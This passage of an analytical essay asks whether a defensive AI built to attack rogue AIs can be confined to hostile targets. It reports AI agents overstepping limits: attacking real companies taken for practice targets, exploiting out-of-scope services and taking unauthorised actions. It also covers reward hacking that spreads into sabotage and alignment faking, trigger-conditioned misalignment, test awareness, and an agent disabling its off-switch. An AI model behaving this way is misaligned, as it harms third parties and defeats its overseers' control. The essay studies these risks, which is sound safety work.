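A defender could wait until a system does something hostile instead of trying to predict its intentions. At the accounting firm, the defensive AI would ignore an unfamiliar program that was only reading files and act once it began sending clients' bank details to a rented server. This should prevent many false positives. Honeypots make waiting less risky, because stealing a fake password exposes an intruder without doing any damage.

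A system's actions can also be misleading evidence of hostility. An employee might be sending the bank details to a new payroll company. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers may learn to take over other people's agents by feeding them malicious instructions. The firm's own scheduling assistant might then carry out the theft, and the firm would want to repair the assistant rather than destroy it. Even a genuine attack can come from an agent that has misunderstood its situation, like the Claude models that mistook real companies for practice targets.

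Whether to wait depends on what the delay would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a system is hostile, *L* the harm that the defender would prevent by acting now instead of later, and *C* the harm it would do by hitting a harmless system. Acting now is better on average when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

For the original detector, *p* is about 9% for each system it flags, so acting immediately makes sense only if *L* is more than about ten times *C*. Disconnecting an office computer for an hour might well meet this condition, but wiping it probably would not. The calculation assumes that the defensive AI's owner gives harm to strangers the same weight as harm to the firm, and a target rule would have to require this.

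A fast opponent makes *L* larger. If the rogue AI doubled its copies every ten minutes, one copy would become 64 during an hour's wait. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the fastest quarter of attackers stole data four times as quickly in 2025 as in 2024. As with the Patriots, another minute of gathering evidence might prevent a mistake, but the defender may be unable to wait that long.

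Waiting also works badly against a patient opponent, which may never do anything that looks hostile to the defender. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts and give them to different AI models. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, combining two models produced working malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the attacker used either model alone. Because each company that supplied a model would have seen only part of the job, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange in which AI companies and cloud providers would pool their warnings.

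The cost of waiting is highest when the first openly hostile act does irreversible harm, as the release of a pathogen would.

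## Can training confine harmful behaviour to one kind of target?

Even a defensive AI that could perfectly tell hostile systems from harmless ones would keep to the target rule only if it were disposed to leave the harmless ones alone. The obvious way to train this disposition is to fine-tune a model on examples of disabling hostile systems and sparing harmless ones, but the model might learn a different rule that fits the same examples. Learning to do harm in one situation might also make it more harmful in others.

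### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose every hostile system in the training examples is attacking somebody, runs an AI model and is missing from the firm's list of approved machines, while every harmless system has none of these features. A rule based on any one of the three would get every example right. The features can combine in eight ways, but the examples cover only two of them and don't show how to treat the other six. So 2^6, or 64, rules fit the examples perfectly. Under one of them, the AI attacks any machine that is missing from the list, such as an employee's new laptop.

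Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed a model learning the wrong rule in this way. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which was easier than learning to look for coins and earned the same reward during training.

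The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They point out that it may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent weapon might do nothing useful, but one that had learned the wrong rule could be effective at destroying the wrong computers.

The agent did much better with more varied training, even when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. So developers may not have to show a defensive AI every kind of harmless system. But the CoinRun researchers knew which feature had misled the agent. The developers of a defensive AI would have to think of the misleading cases themselves, such as a new laptop, a nightly backup or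 a security tester's scanner, and an opponent would look for any they had missed.

Developers can state the rule to a language model in words, which they could not do with the CoinRun agent. Training examples can still teach the model much more than anyone intended.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning.

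The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. When asked questions unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and said that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind.

The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how the model usually behaved, but even 6% is alarming for a model whose training examples contained only code.

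Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, and neither became broadly misaligned. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as showing students what a security hole looks like.

Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the requests. The original examples fit a malicious assistant better, because a helpful one has no reason to slip a security hole into a user's program. Adding the classroom request gives a helpful assistant a reason to write the same code.

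This is encouraging for training a defensive AI, because deleting a thief's program at the computer owner's request looks much more like the classroom examples than the original ones. Developers should therefore include the reason for each attack in the training examples.

A later experiment makes the control less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained the newer GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples, then asked it questions worded like those examples, including a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when the same questions came without that wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

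In GPT-4.1, then, the stated purpose had not removed all the misalignment, and had become a cue that triggered what remained. This is a problem for a defensive AI because the cue would be present whenever the AI was working. Anyone ordering it to delete an intruder would normally mention that the target is hostile and that the owner has given permission.

### Harm behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model also showed broad misalignment only when the trigger was present. A target rule is a kind of trigger, since the AI should do harm only when it meets a hostile system. The experiment suggests that training can make harmful behaviour depend on a condition, but that the behaviour may be much broader than the training examples when the condition is met.

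Dubiński and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles a target rule more closely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if they contained fish or seafood. A fifth of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry.

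Neither question was about cooking, so the condition had spread from fish dishes to anything connected with the sea. The harm had also spread, from poison to bad advice in general. If a defensive AI generalised in the same way, it might behave perfectly during routine work. But while pursuing an intruder, when it would have its most powerful passwords, it might deceive its supervisors or damage a machine that merely resembled an infected one.

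The table shows how often models in these experiments gave misaligned answers. The fish-recipe figure in the last column is the highest of the three rates the researchers highlight. The other figures are averages over several questions.

| Training examples | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Almost 0% | 7.1% |
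| Recipes, poisonous only if they contain fish | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | GPT-4o | Almost 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing ordinary chat into the training mostly hid the problem, while extended training on ordinary chat afterwards nearly removed it. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so even 0.41% was an increase.

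These were answers to questions, not attacks on computers, and the rates with the fish trigger were fairly low. The recipes also included no reason for the poison. A target rule would provide both a condition and a good reason for the harm, and the two together might work better than either did alone.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why a model can learn to be generally malicious when it only needed to learn to write bad code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo and Turner's team found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different patterns in a model's internal activity, and that ordinary fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default.

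To get a narrow version, Soligo and colleagues had to add a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

error on the harmful examples + *β* × change in the model's answers on other subjects

The second part penalises the model for behaving differently from the original model where the harmful examples do not apply. It measures the difference between the two models' probabilities using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *β* sets how much the penalty counts. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad advice on one subject while staying normal on others. But the broad solution still needed a smaller change to the model to fit the examples equally well, and it was more stable when the researchers disturbed it.

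One way to think about this is that "be malicious" is a single change that accounts for every harmful example, while "be malicious about code and nothing else" requires the same change plus an exception for everything else. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule instead of adding a penalty. It found no strong case in which a model fitted the training examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

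The penalty's success is probably the most encouraging technical result for a target rule, because it shows that a model can learn a narrow harmful habit. But developers have to choose the "other subjects". This is easy for bad medical advice, since almost any non-medical subject will do, but for a defensive AI the important cases are harmless systems that look hostile. Penalising changes in how it writes poetry would do little to protect the accounting firm's backup server, so its developers would again have to anticipate the difficult cases.

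*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences, including a penalty of this kind. The best was to mix into the training data general examples that an aligned model would be likely to produce and a misaligned one would not. Dubiński and colleagues warn that this is still a form of mixing, and in their experiments mixing hid misalignment from ordinary tests.

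Researchers disagree about why the generalisation is so broad, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls an open question. They also disagree about how robust the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but did so consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that details as trivial as answer length in the training data could change the results considerably.

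Schreiber and Goldstein also found a simple remedy, stopping training early. Models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping in time would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Emergent misalignment is therefore neither universal nor inevitable. But larger models tended to be more prone to it, and the two open models that consistently showed it both had more than 200 billion weights. A defender facing a strong opponent would want a large model. Stopping training early was not always enough to prevent the misalignment. When given adversarial prompts, which a rogue AI would have every reason to try, the early version of one of those two models behaved much like the fully trained one.

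### When cheating spreads

In the experiments so far, people wrote or chose the harmful examples. A model can also learn bad behaviour by itself during reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. One example is reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training process where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to be better aligned than it was.

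A defensive AI would probably learn in a similar way, by practising on a cyber range that rewards it for removing intruders. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would be trying to earn a high score. If the range counted an intruder as gone when no alarm had sounded for an hour, the AI could earn full marks by switching off the alarms.

The most effective remedy in Anthropic's study was to add a line during training telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. The technique, known as inoculation prompting, probably works because cheating with permission does not teach the model that it is the kind of AI that breaks rules. Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

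*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that preventing the cheating and using varied safety training also worked. When Anthropic's safety training consisted only of chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in conversation, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where it acted as an agent. This matters for a defensive AI because it would spend most of its time acting as an agent.

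Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at AISI with open models and reported mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models reliably learned to cheat but did not reliably become misaligned. One model framed a human colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but gave misaligned responses only a few per cent of the time on the others. Permission to cheat did not clearly reduce misalignment. A prompt inviting the model to hack gave the highest average rate of misalignment, although the uncertainty was large.

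In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the problem and the remedy in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then tried to teach the model the same lesson in advance, so that developers would not have to control every later stage of training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws.

The model seemed to have taken in the lesson, since it spoke well of reward hacking and held to that view when the researchers argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A defensive AI might also explain its target rule well, defend it in argument and still drift away from it during later training, so its developers would have to repeat the checks after every update.

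Training a model with permission to misbehave can also cause a later prohibition to trigger the behaviour it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would, using an inoculation prompt that told it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without any such instruction, the trained model rarely claimed to be Hitler. But when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", it often did, apparently because the instruction shared words with the original prompt. If a defensive AI were trained this way, a reminder never to attack harmless systems could similarly make it more likely to attack them.

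This is less likely with Anthropic's method, in which a model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that each of these features reduced the misalignment caused by repeating the inoculation prompt. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's cut its misalignment rate from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, adding another model's reasoning to the training examples cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

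### Models trained for security work

The optimistic reading of this is that the stated purpose matters a great deal, so a model that learns to hack for people who have permission need not become generally harmful. In 2026, OpenAI released models that provide a partial test of this idea.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to find unknown flaws, combine them into working attacks and refuse fewer risky requests. Only vetted security teams can use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced attack techniques. Sol completed 2% even with its external cyber safeguards removed, so most of the difference must come from the model itself.

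If willingness to attack spread like the bad behaviour in the insecure-code experiment, GPT-5.6-Cyber should have been more likely than Sol to attack systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's test for this, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives an agent a hard or impossible task and the chance to exploit a service outside its scope. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48.2% of the time, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

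If both figures come from the same version of the test, the model that was far more willing to attack exceeded its limits about a ninth as often. Other differences in training could explain the gap, so the figures don't prove that purpose caused it. They do suggest that developers can make a model more willing to attack without making it less willing to respect limits.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, is the closest real case to a weapon trained to attack only permitted targets. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find and test exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. The model is better at hacking than its predecessor, solving 48.5% of ExploitGym tasks compared with 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Yet it attacked an out-of-scope service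 in only 0.07% of runs, and never when it had OpenAI's safety instructions.

This is a large improvement and the best evidence that training can restrain a capable attacker. But the test may overstate the model's restraint. It imitates the Hugging Face incident, and according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model's training included a simulation of the same incident. Similarly, the CoinRun agent did very well as long as the coin was where it had been in training.

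The model might also have recognised that it was being tested. ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Fouad Matin, who leads OpenAI's cybersecurity preparedness work, said this was still a concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model that GPT-6 Cyber is based on, warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

None of these experiments trained a model to attack only hostile AI. The research models wrote insecure code and poisoned recipes, and cheated on programming tests. GPT-6 Cyber learned to attack targets its users had authorised, including ones that were not hostile, such as practice servers.

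A human decides what is in scope for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model has to respect that decision. Its record is therefore limited evidence about a hunter that had to decide for itself, during a conflict, which strangers' machines were hostile. Nobody has published a test of whether training can make a model do that reliably.

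## Can limits on side effects keep a powerful agent within a narrow scope?

If training cannot reliably teach an AI whom to attack, its designers could instead limit how much it changes, how unusual its actions are, or how much harm it does on average. Researchers proposed most of these limits for powerful agents whose goals omit something important. The goal "remove the intruder", for example, omits the accounting firm's payroll, its backups and everybody else's computers. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains side effects with nearly the same example, an AI that has to eliminate a computer virus but should avoid deleting files unnecessarily.

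### Limited tasks and their loopholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a task-directed AI, described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, is an AI that follows a series of human orders, each small enough to complete with limited effort. "Remove the intruder from these forty computers" would qualify, but "protect the world from rogue AIs" would not. Such an AI can ask its users questions as it works, and it needs only enough power for the job. Its designers have to describe only what doing the task safely looks like, which should be easier than describing everything people value. According to the entry, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

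A limited task does not by itself limit the methods. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, uses the example of an AI that must paint all cars pink without filling everything it can reach with pink cars. Similarly, a defensive AI assigned to clear forty infected computers could do it by wiping all four hundred in the building.

Current agents take unauthorised actions on much easier tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included unauthorised changes, which a test that counted only successes would have missed. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for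 the other kinds of trap.

Asking the user would resolve an ambiguity, but models do not always learn to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a test task left this unclear. Asking also takes time. In a discussion below the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI that needed a human for every medium- or long-term decision would be at an enormous disadvantage. He would have the AI predict the human's answer instead. Yudkowsky replies that an AI might learn to avoid unnecessary side effects long before it could predict human opinion well enough for this. Christiano doubts that anyone can define harm without predicting what the user would call harm.

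Another response is to forbid each bad method as it comes to light. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may fail. If programmers penalise the plan an AI considers best, its next-best plan is likely to be a very similar one that just avoids the penalty. In the entry's example, an AI wants to make people happy by giving them heroin. When its programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a new drug, then to paying people to administer heroin for it. Similarly, if the accounting firm forbade its defensive AI to delete backups, the AI might encrypt them and destroy the key.

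Arbital gives three conditions for this problem. The AI must search for whatever achieves its goal, it must have too many options for anyone to list, and its programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses has too few options to meet the second condition, but defending a computer network from attack meets all three.

Real AI systems have switched to a similar strategy when circumstances changed. A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after the rules changed, it found a new strategy close to the old one. Similarly, when Claude Mythos 5 learned that the Python package registry PyPI was real, it sometimes looked for a simulated registry to attack instead.

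Christiano thinks few sensible people would build an AI that maximises a goal subject to a list of exceptions, because the design is obviously hopeless. He may be right about AI laboratories, but security teams use lists of exceptions every day, and a firm in a hurry would probably write one for its AI.

### Penalising change

An impact measure is a formula that penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. It needs no list of forbidden acts, so it should leave fewer loopholes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose that an AI should maximise:

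*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* measures how well the AI does its task, *R* measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody switched the AI on, and *μ* is the weight given to that difference. To calculate *R*, the AI could predict millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI taking over the world could hardly avoid changing some of them.

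Limiting an AI's impact becomes a problem when people want a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth changes a great deal. Stopping a dangerous rogue AI would also have a large impact, so a defensive AI would face the largest penalty when people most needed it to act.

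They suggest two ways round this. One is to use two AIs. Each supplies half of the laser's coordinates and cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give its half without expecting any impact. This fails if the AIs can see that they are both running, which defensive AIs watching the same network probably would.

The other option is to exempt the desired result from the penalty. The accounting firm's AI would compare the outcome of its plan with a world in which it was never switched on and the staff removed the intruder themselves. It would then incur no penalty for removing the intruder, but would still incur one if it also wiped the payroll. This looks much more useful for a defensive AI. However, the proposal requires a reasonable chance of removing the intruder without the AI. The firm's staff might have that chance against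 an ordinary criminal, but probably not against a rogue AI that only another powerful AI could beat.

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what an agent makes impossible. Their measure, relative reachability, gives an agent the penalty:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *s*) is near 1 if the agent could quickly get from state *x* to state *s*, and 0 if it never could (this *R* is unrelated to the one in the previous formula). The penalty compares the current state *c* with a baseline state *b*. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus *β* times this penalty.

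Suppose the firm's network has 1,000 possible states, and the payroll records exist in 500 of them. Erasing the only copy of the records makes those 500 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the rogue AI is also running in 500 states, erasing its last copy carries the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. The firm could give no weight to states that contain the rogue AI, but somebody would then have to recognise it, which was the original problem.

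Relative reachability does have one clear benefit for a defensive AI. The version that ignores how long a change takes to undo penalizes only irreversible changes, so the AI would have a reason to keep an encrypted copy of everything it deleted. The owner of a wrongly deleted program could then get it back.

### One strike, two settings

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real one, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them. With the penalty written as an average, which is how Krakovna and colleagues present it, the agent's score for an action is:

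reward − *λ* × average change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals

Turner and colleagues actually add up the changes and divide by a scaling factor, but the effect is similar. They measure each change relative to doing nothing, and count increases and decreases equally.

Suppose a strike on a system that the defensive AI has labelled hostile earns 10 points and changes the auxiliary goals by 4 on average. With *λ* = 3, the score is 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, so the AI refuses every strike. With *λ* = 1, the score is 10 − 1 × 4 = 6, so it accepts every strike, including those on harmless systems mislabelled as hostile. The AI switches between these policies at *λ* = 2.5, and no value of *λ* makes it attack only the systems that are actually hostile.

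The measure could still distinguish between targets if some strikes changed more than others. If deleting the payroll server changed the auxiliary goals by 12, then with *λ* = 2 the AI would delete an ordinary program (10 − 8 = 2) but leave the server alone (10 − 24 = −14). That would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but the measure protects systems because they are important, whether or not they are hostile. A rogue AI could therefore avoid deletion by running on the payroll server, while a stranger's old laptop would have almost no protection.

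The experiments gave encouraging results on a simpler problem. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out, and in another it had to avoid bumping into a person. The full method passed all five tests, while the version of relative reachability they compared it with passed three. An ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person.

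The auxiliary goals in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough. The agent didn't need to be told that crates or people mattered, because pushing or hitting things affected its ability to achieve many different goals. In the same experiments, the agent never reached its main goal with any *λ* above 1. Reaching that goal ended the episode and removed all the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so it brought a reward of 1 and a penalty of *λ*.

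Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a high *λ* and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe, because the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and then skip past safe behaviour to dangerous behaviour at the next one. There might even be no safe setting. Trial and error works in a gridworld because a ruined crate does no real harm, but the owner of a defensive AI would discover that *λ* was too low when the AI attacked something it shouldn't have.

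### Doing nothing during an attack

All these measures compare the agent's actions with a baseline, and most of the candidate baselines involve doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines and found that two gave agents bad incentives. The table also shows what a defensive AI might do under each baseline.

| Baseline | What happened in the gridworlds | What a defensive AI might do |
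|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | The agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person could not eat it | Stop staff from replacing old computers |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase, collected its reward, then put the vase back where it would break | Remove the intruder, then let it back in |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent behaved well | Destroy files that the intruder was about to destroy |

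When combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, the last baseline avoided every bad behaviour the researchers tested for, but it fails in one case they identify. When a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An AI driver would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Throughout an attack, a defensive AI is in the same position as the driver on the winding road, because doing nothing leads to disaster. Suppose an intruder will scramble the firm's disks in ten minutes unless somebody stops it. The AI could wipe the payroll server to remove one copy of the intruder, even if it could have saved the server. Relative reachability would not penalize this, because the server's data would also be lost if the AI did nothing.

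Attainable utility preservation has the opposite problem, because it also penalises improvements. If the AI stops the intruder, it can achieve far more of its auxiliary goals than if it had done nothing, so it incurs a large penalty. The penalty grows with the damage the intruder would have done.

Designers could penalise only decreases in what the AI can achieve, but that would make it harder to switch off. Shutdown would leave it unable to achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown counts as an increase, which would not be penalised. When Turner and colleagues tested this with an off-switch, the version penalising only decreases disabled the switch, while the full method, which also penalises increases, left it alone. But a defensive AI that is penalised for increases hesitates to rescue people, so designers would have to accept either that hesitation or an AI that resists its owner.

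A better baseline might be a cautious human response, such as disconnecting the infected machines and calling an expert. Krakovna and colleagues similarly suggest "following the road" as the baseline for the driver, but note that such baselines are hard to define without knowing the task. The cautious human response would also need updating as the attack changed.

Computing the penalty is difficult too. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every possible state with every other, which is impractical for environments much larger than a gridworld. Attainable utility preservation needs only an estimate of how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal, but a defensive AI would make those estimates about machines that its opponent might control.

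### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how unusual an agent's actions are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well they should achieve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the best 1% if *q* = 0.01).

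Picking at random from the top 1% makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected cost can therefore be at most 100 times as high, provided that costs are never negative. In general:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / *q*

Suppose the firm's staff wrongly destroy a harmless system in one response out of 1,000. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer would do so in at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 of its responses, or one in ten. It would reach this limit only if all of those harmful responses ranked in the top 1%. That could easily happen here, because wiping a machine removes an intruder more thoroughly than most alternatives.

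One in ten is far too high for a weapon, but the bound covers any kind of damage that people rarely do, even if the designer does not know what it is. Adding a penalty for unusual actions to an ordinary agent's goal does not give this protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent still tends to settle on one action, which might be the one that does huge hidden harm, whereas a quantilizer spreads its choices over many.

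The larger problem is that a quantilizer chooses only among actions in the base distribution. If the firm's records include 10,000 responses and no successful counterattack, the quantilizer will never counterattack successfully. It will choose among the best examples of blocking, patching and isolating. That may be what the firm wants, but then giving the quantilizer harmful capabilities serves no purpose.

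If the records contain one successful counterattack, and it ranks first, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it 1% of the time. To choose it every time, the firm would have to set *q* to 0.0001. The limit on expected harm would then be 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10 harmless systems destroyed per response, which gives no protection if a response can destroy at most one. Nobody has records of people defeating a powerful rogue AI, so the base distribution would contain the fewest successful responses to the emergencies for which people might want such a weapon.

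Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. Suppose a disaster requires two mistakes in a row, and staff make each one independently once in 1,000 decisions. They would cause the disaster about once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make each mistake up to 10% of the time, and so cause the disaster in up to one attempt in 100, or 10,000 times as often. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, whereas an intruder setting a trap would try to make a series of individually reasonable steps end badly.

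Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple simulations with flawed goals. In one, an agent that was supposed to learn to hop was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward fell over. In another, a pinball player found it could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from hundreds or thousands of human attempts, and did better than the maximising agents in all three simulations.

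Quantilizers compared less well with agents that simply imitated people. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was much better than the imitator, but in the other two tasks quantilizers were somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything. The guarantee holds when actions may be much worse than they appear but not much better, and it applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey had to approximate one from a limited number of examples. When hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation still has a guarantee.

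### A budget for harm

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on harm instead of trading it off against reward. The agent learns to maximise its expected reward as long as its expected cost stays below a limit *d*:

maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

One advantage of this over a simple penalty is that no reward, however large, can justify exceeding the limit. Krakovna and colleagues find constraints in general useful when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but too inflexible otherwise. For example, a ban on irreversible changes would prevent an AI from making an omelette. Turner and colleagues doubt that designers can specify every constraint that matters.

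A limit on average harm can also allow rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 0.5 units of harm per operation, and shutting down a hospital's network counts as 1,000 units. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a shutdown adds only 0.1 units to the expected harm, so the agent may take the risk. Over 10,000 operations, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 63%. If the agent caused no other harm, it could take a risk five times as high and stay within the limit.

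A designer could also limit the probability of a disaster directly. That would be better, but someone would have to estimate a very small probability while an opponent was trying to raise it.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine a limit on average harm with a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, and apply both to language-model agents. A group of weaker models scores each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. After each decision, a simple rule adjusts how much the penalty counts:

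new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (harm done − target rate)

The harm done is 1 after a harmful decision and 0 after a safe one, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If the target is 5%, the penalty becomes stricter after each harmful decision and slightly looser after each safe one.

The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases they deliberately made the most thorough one unsafe. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the solutions. The baseline was the solution that took the least work, which was always safe.

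| Setting | Unsafe solution chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to most of its targets, which is impressive because the supervising models were weaker than the agent and had no information about what to look for. But making the agent safer also made it much less useful. With the 5% target, the agent scored only 2.3 percentage points higher than under the most cautious setting, compared with 17 points higher when there was no penalty. The trade-off was much better in a text adventure game, where the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward.

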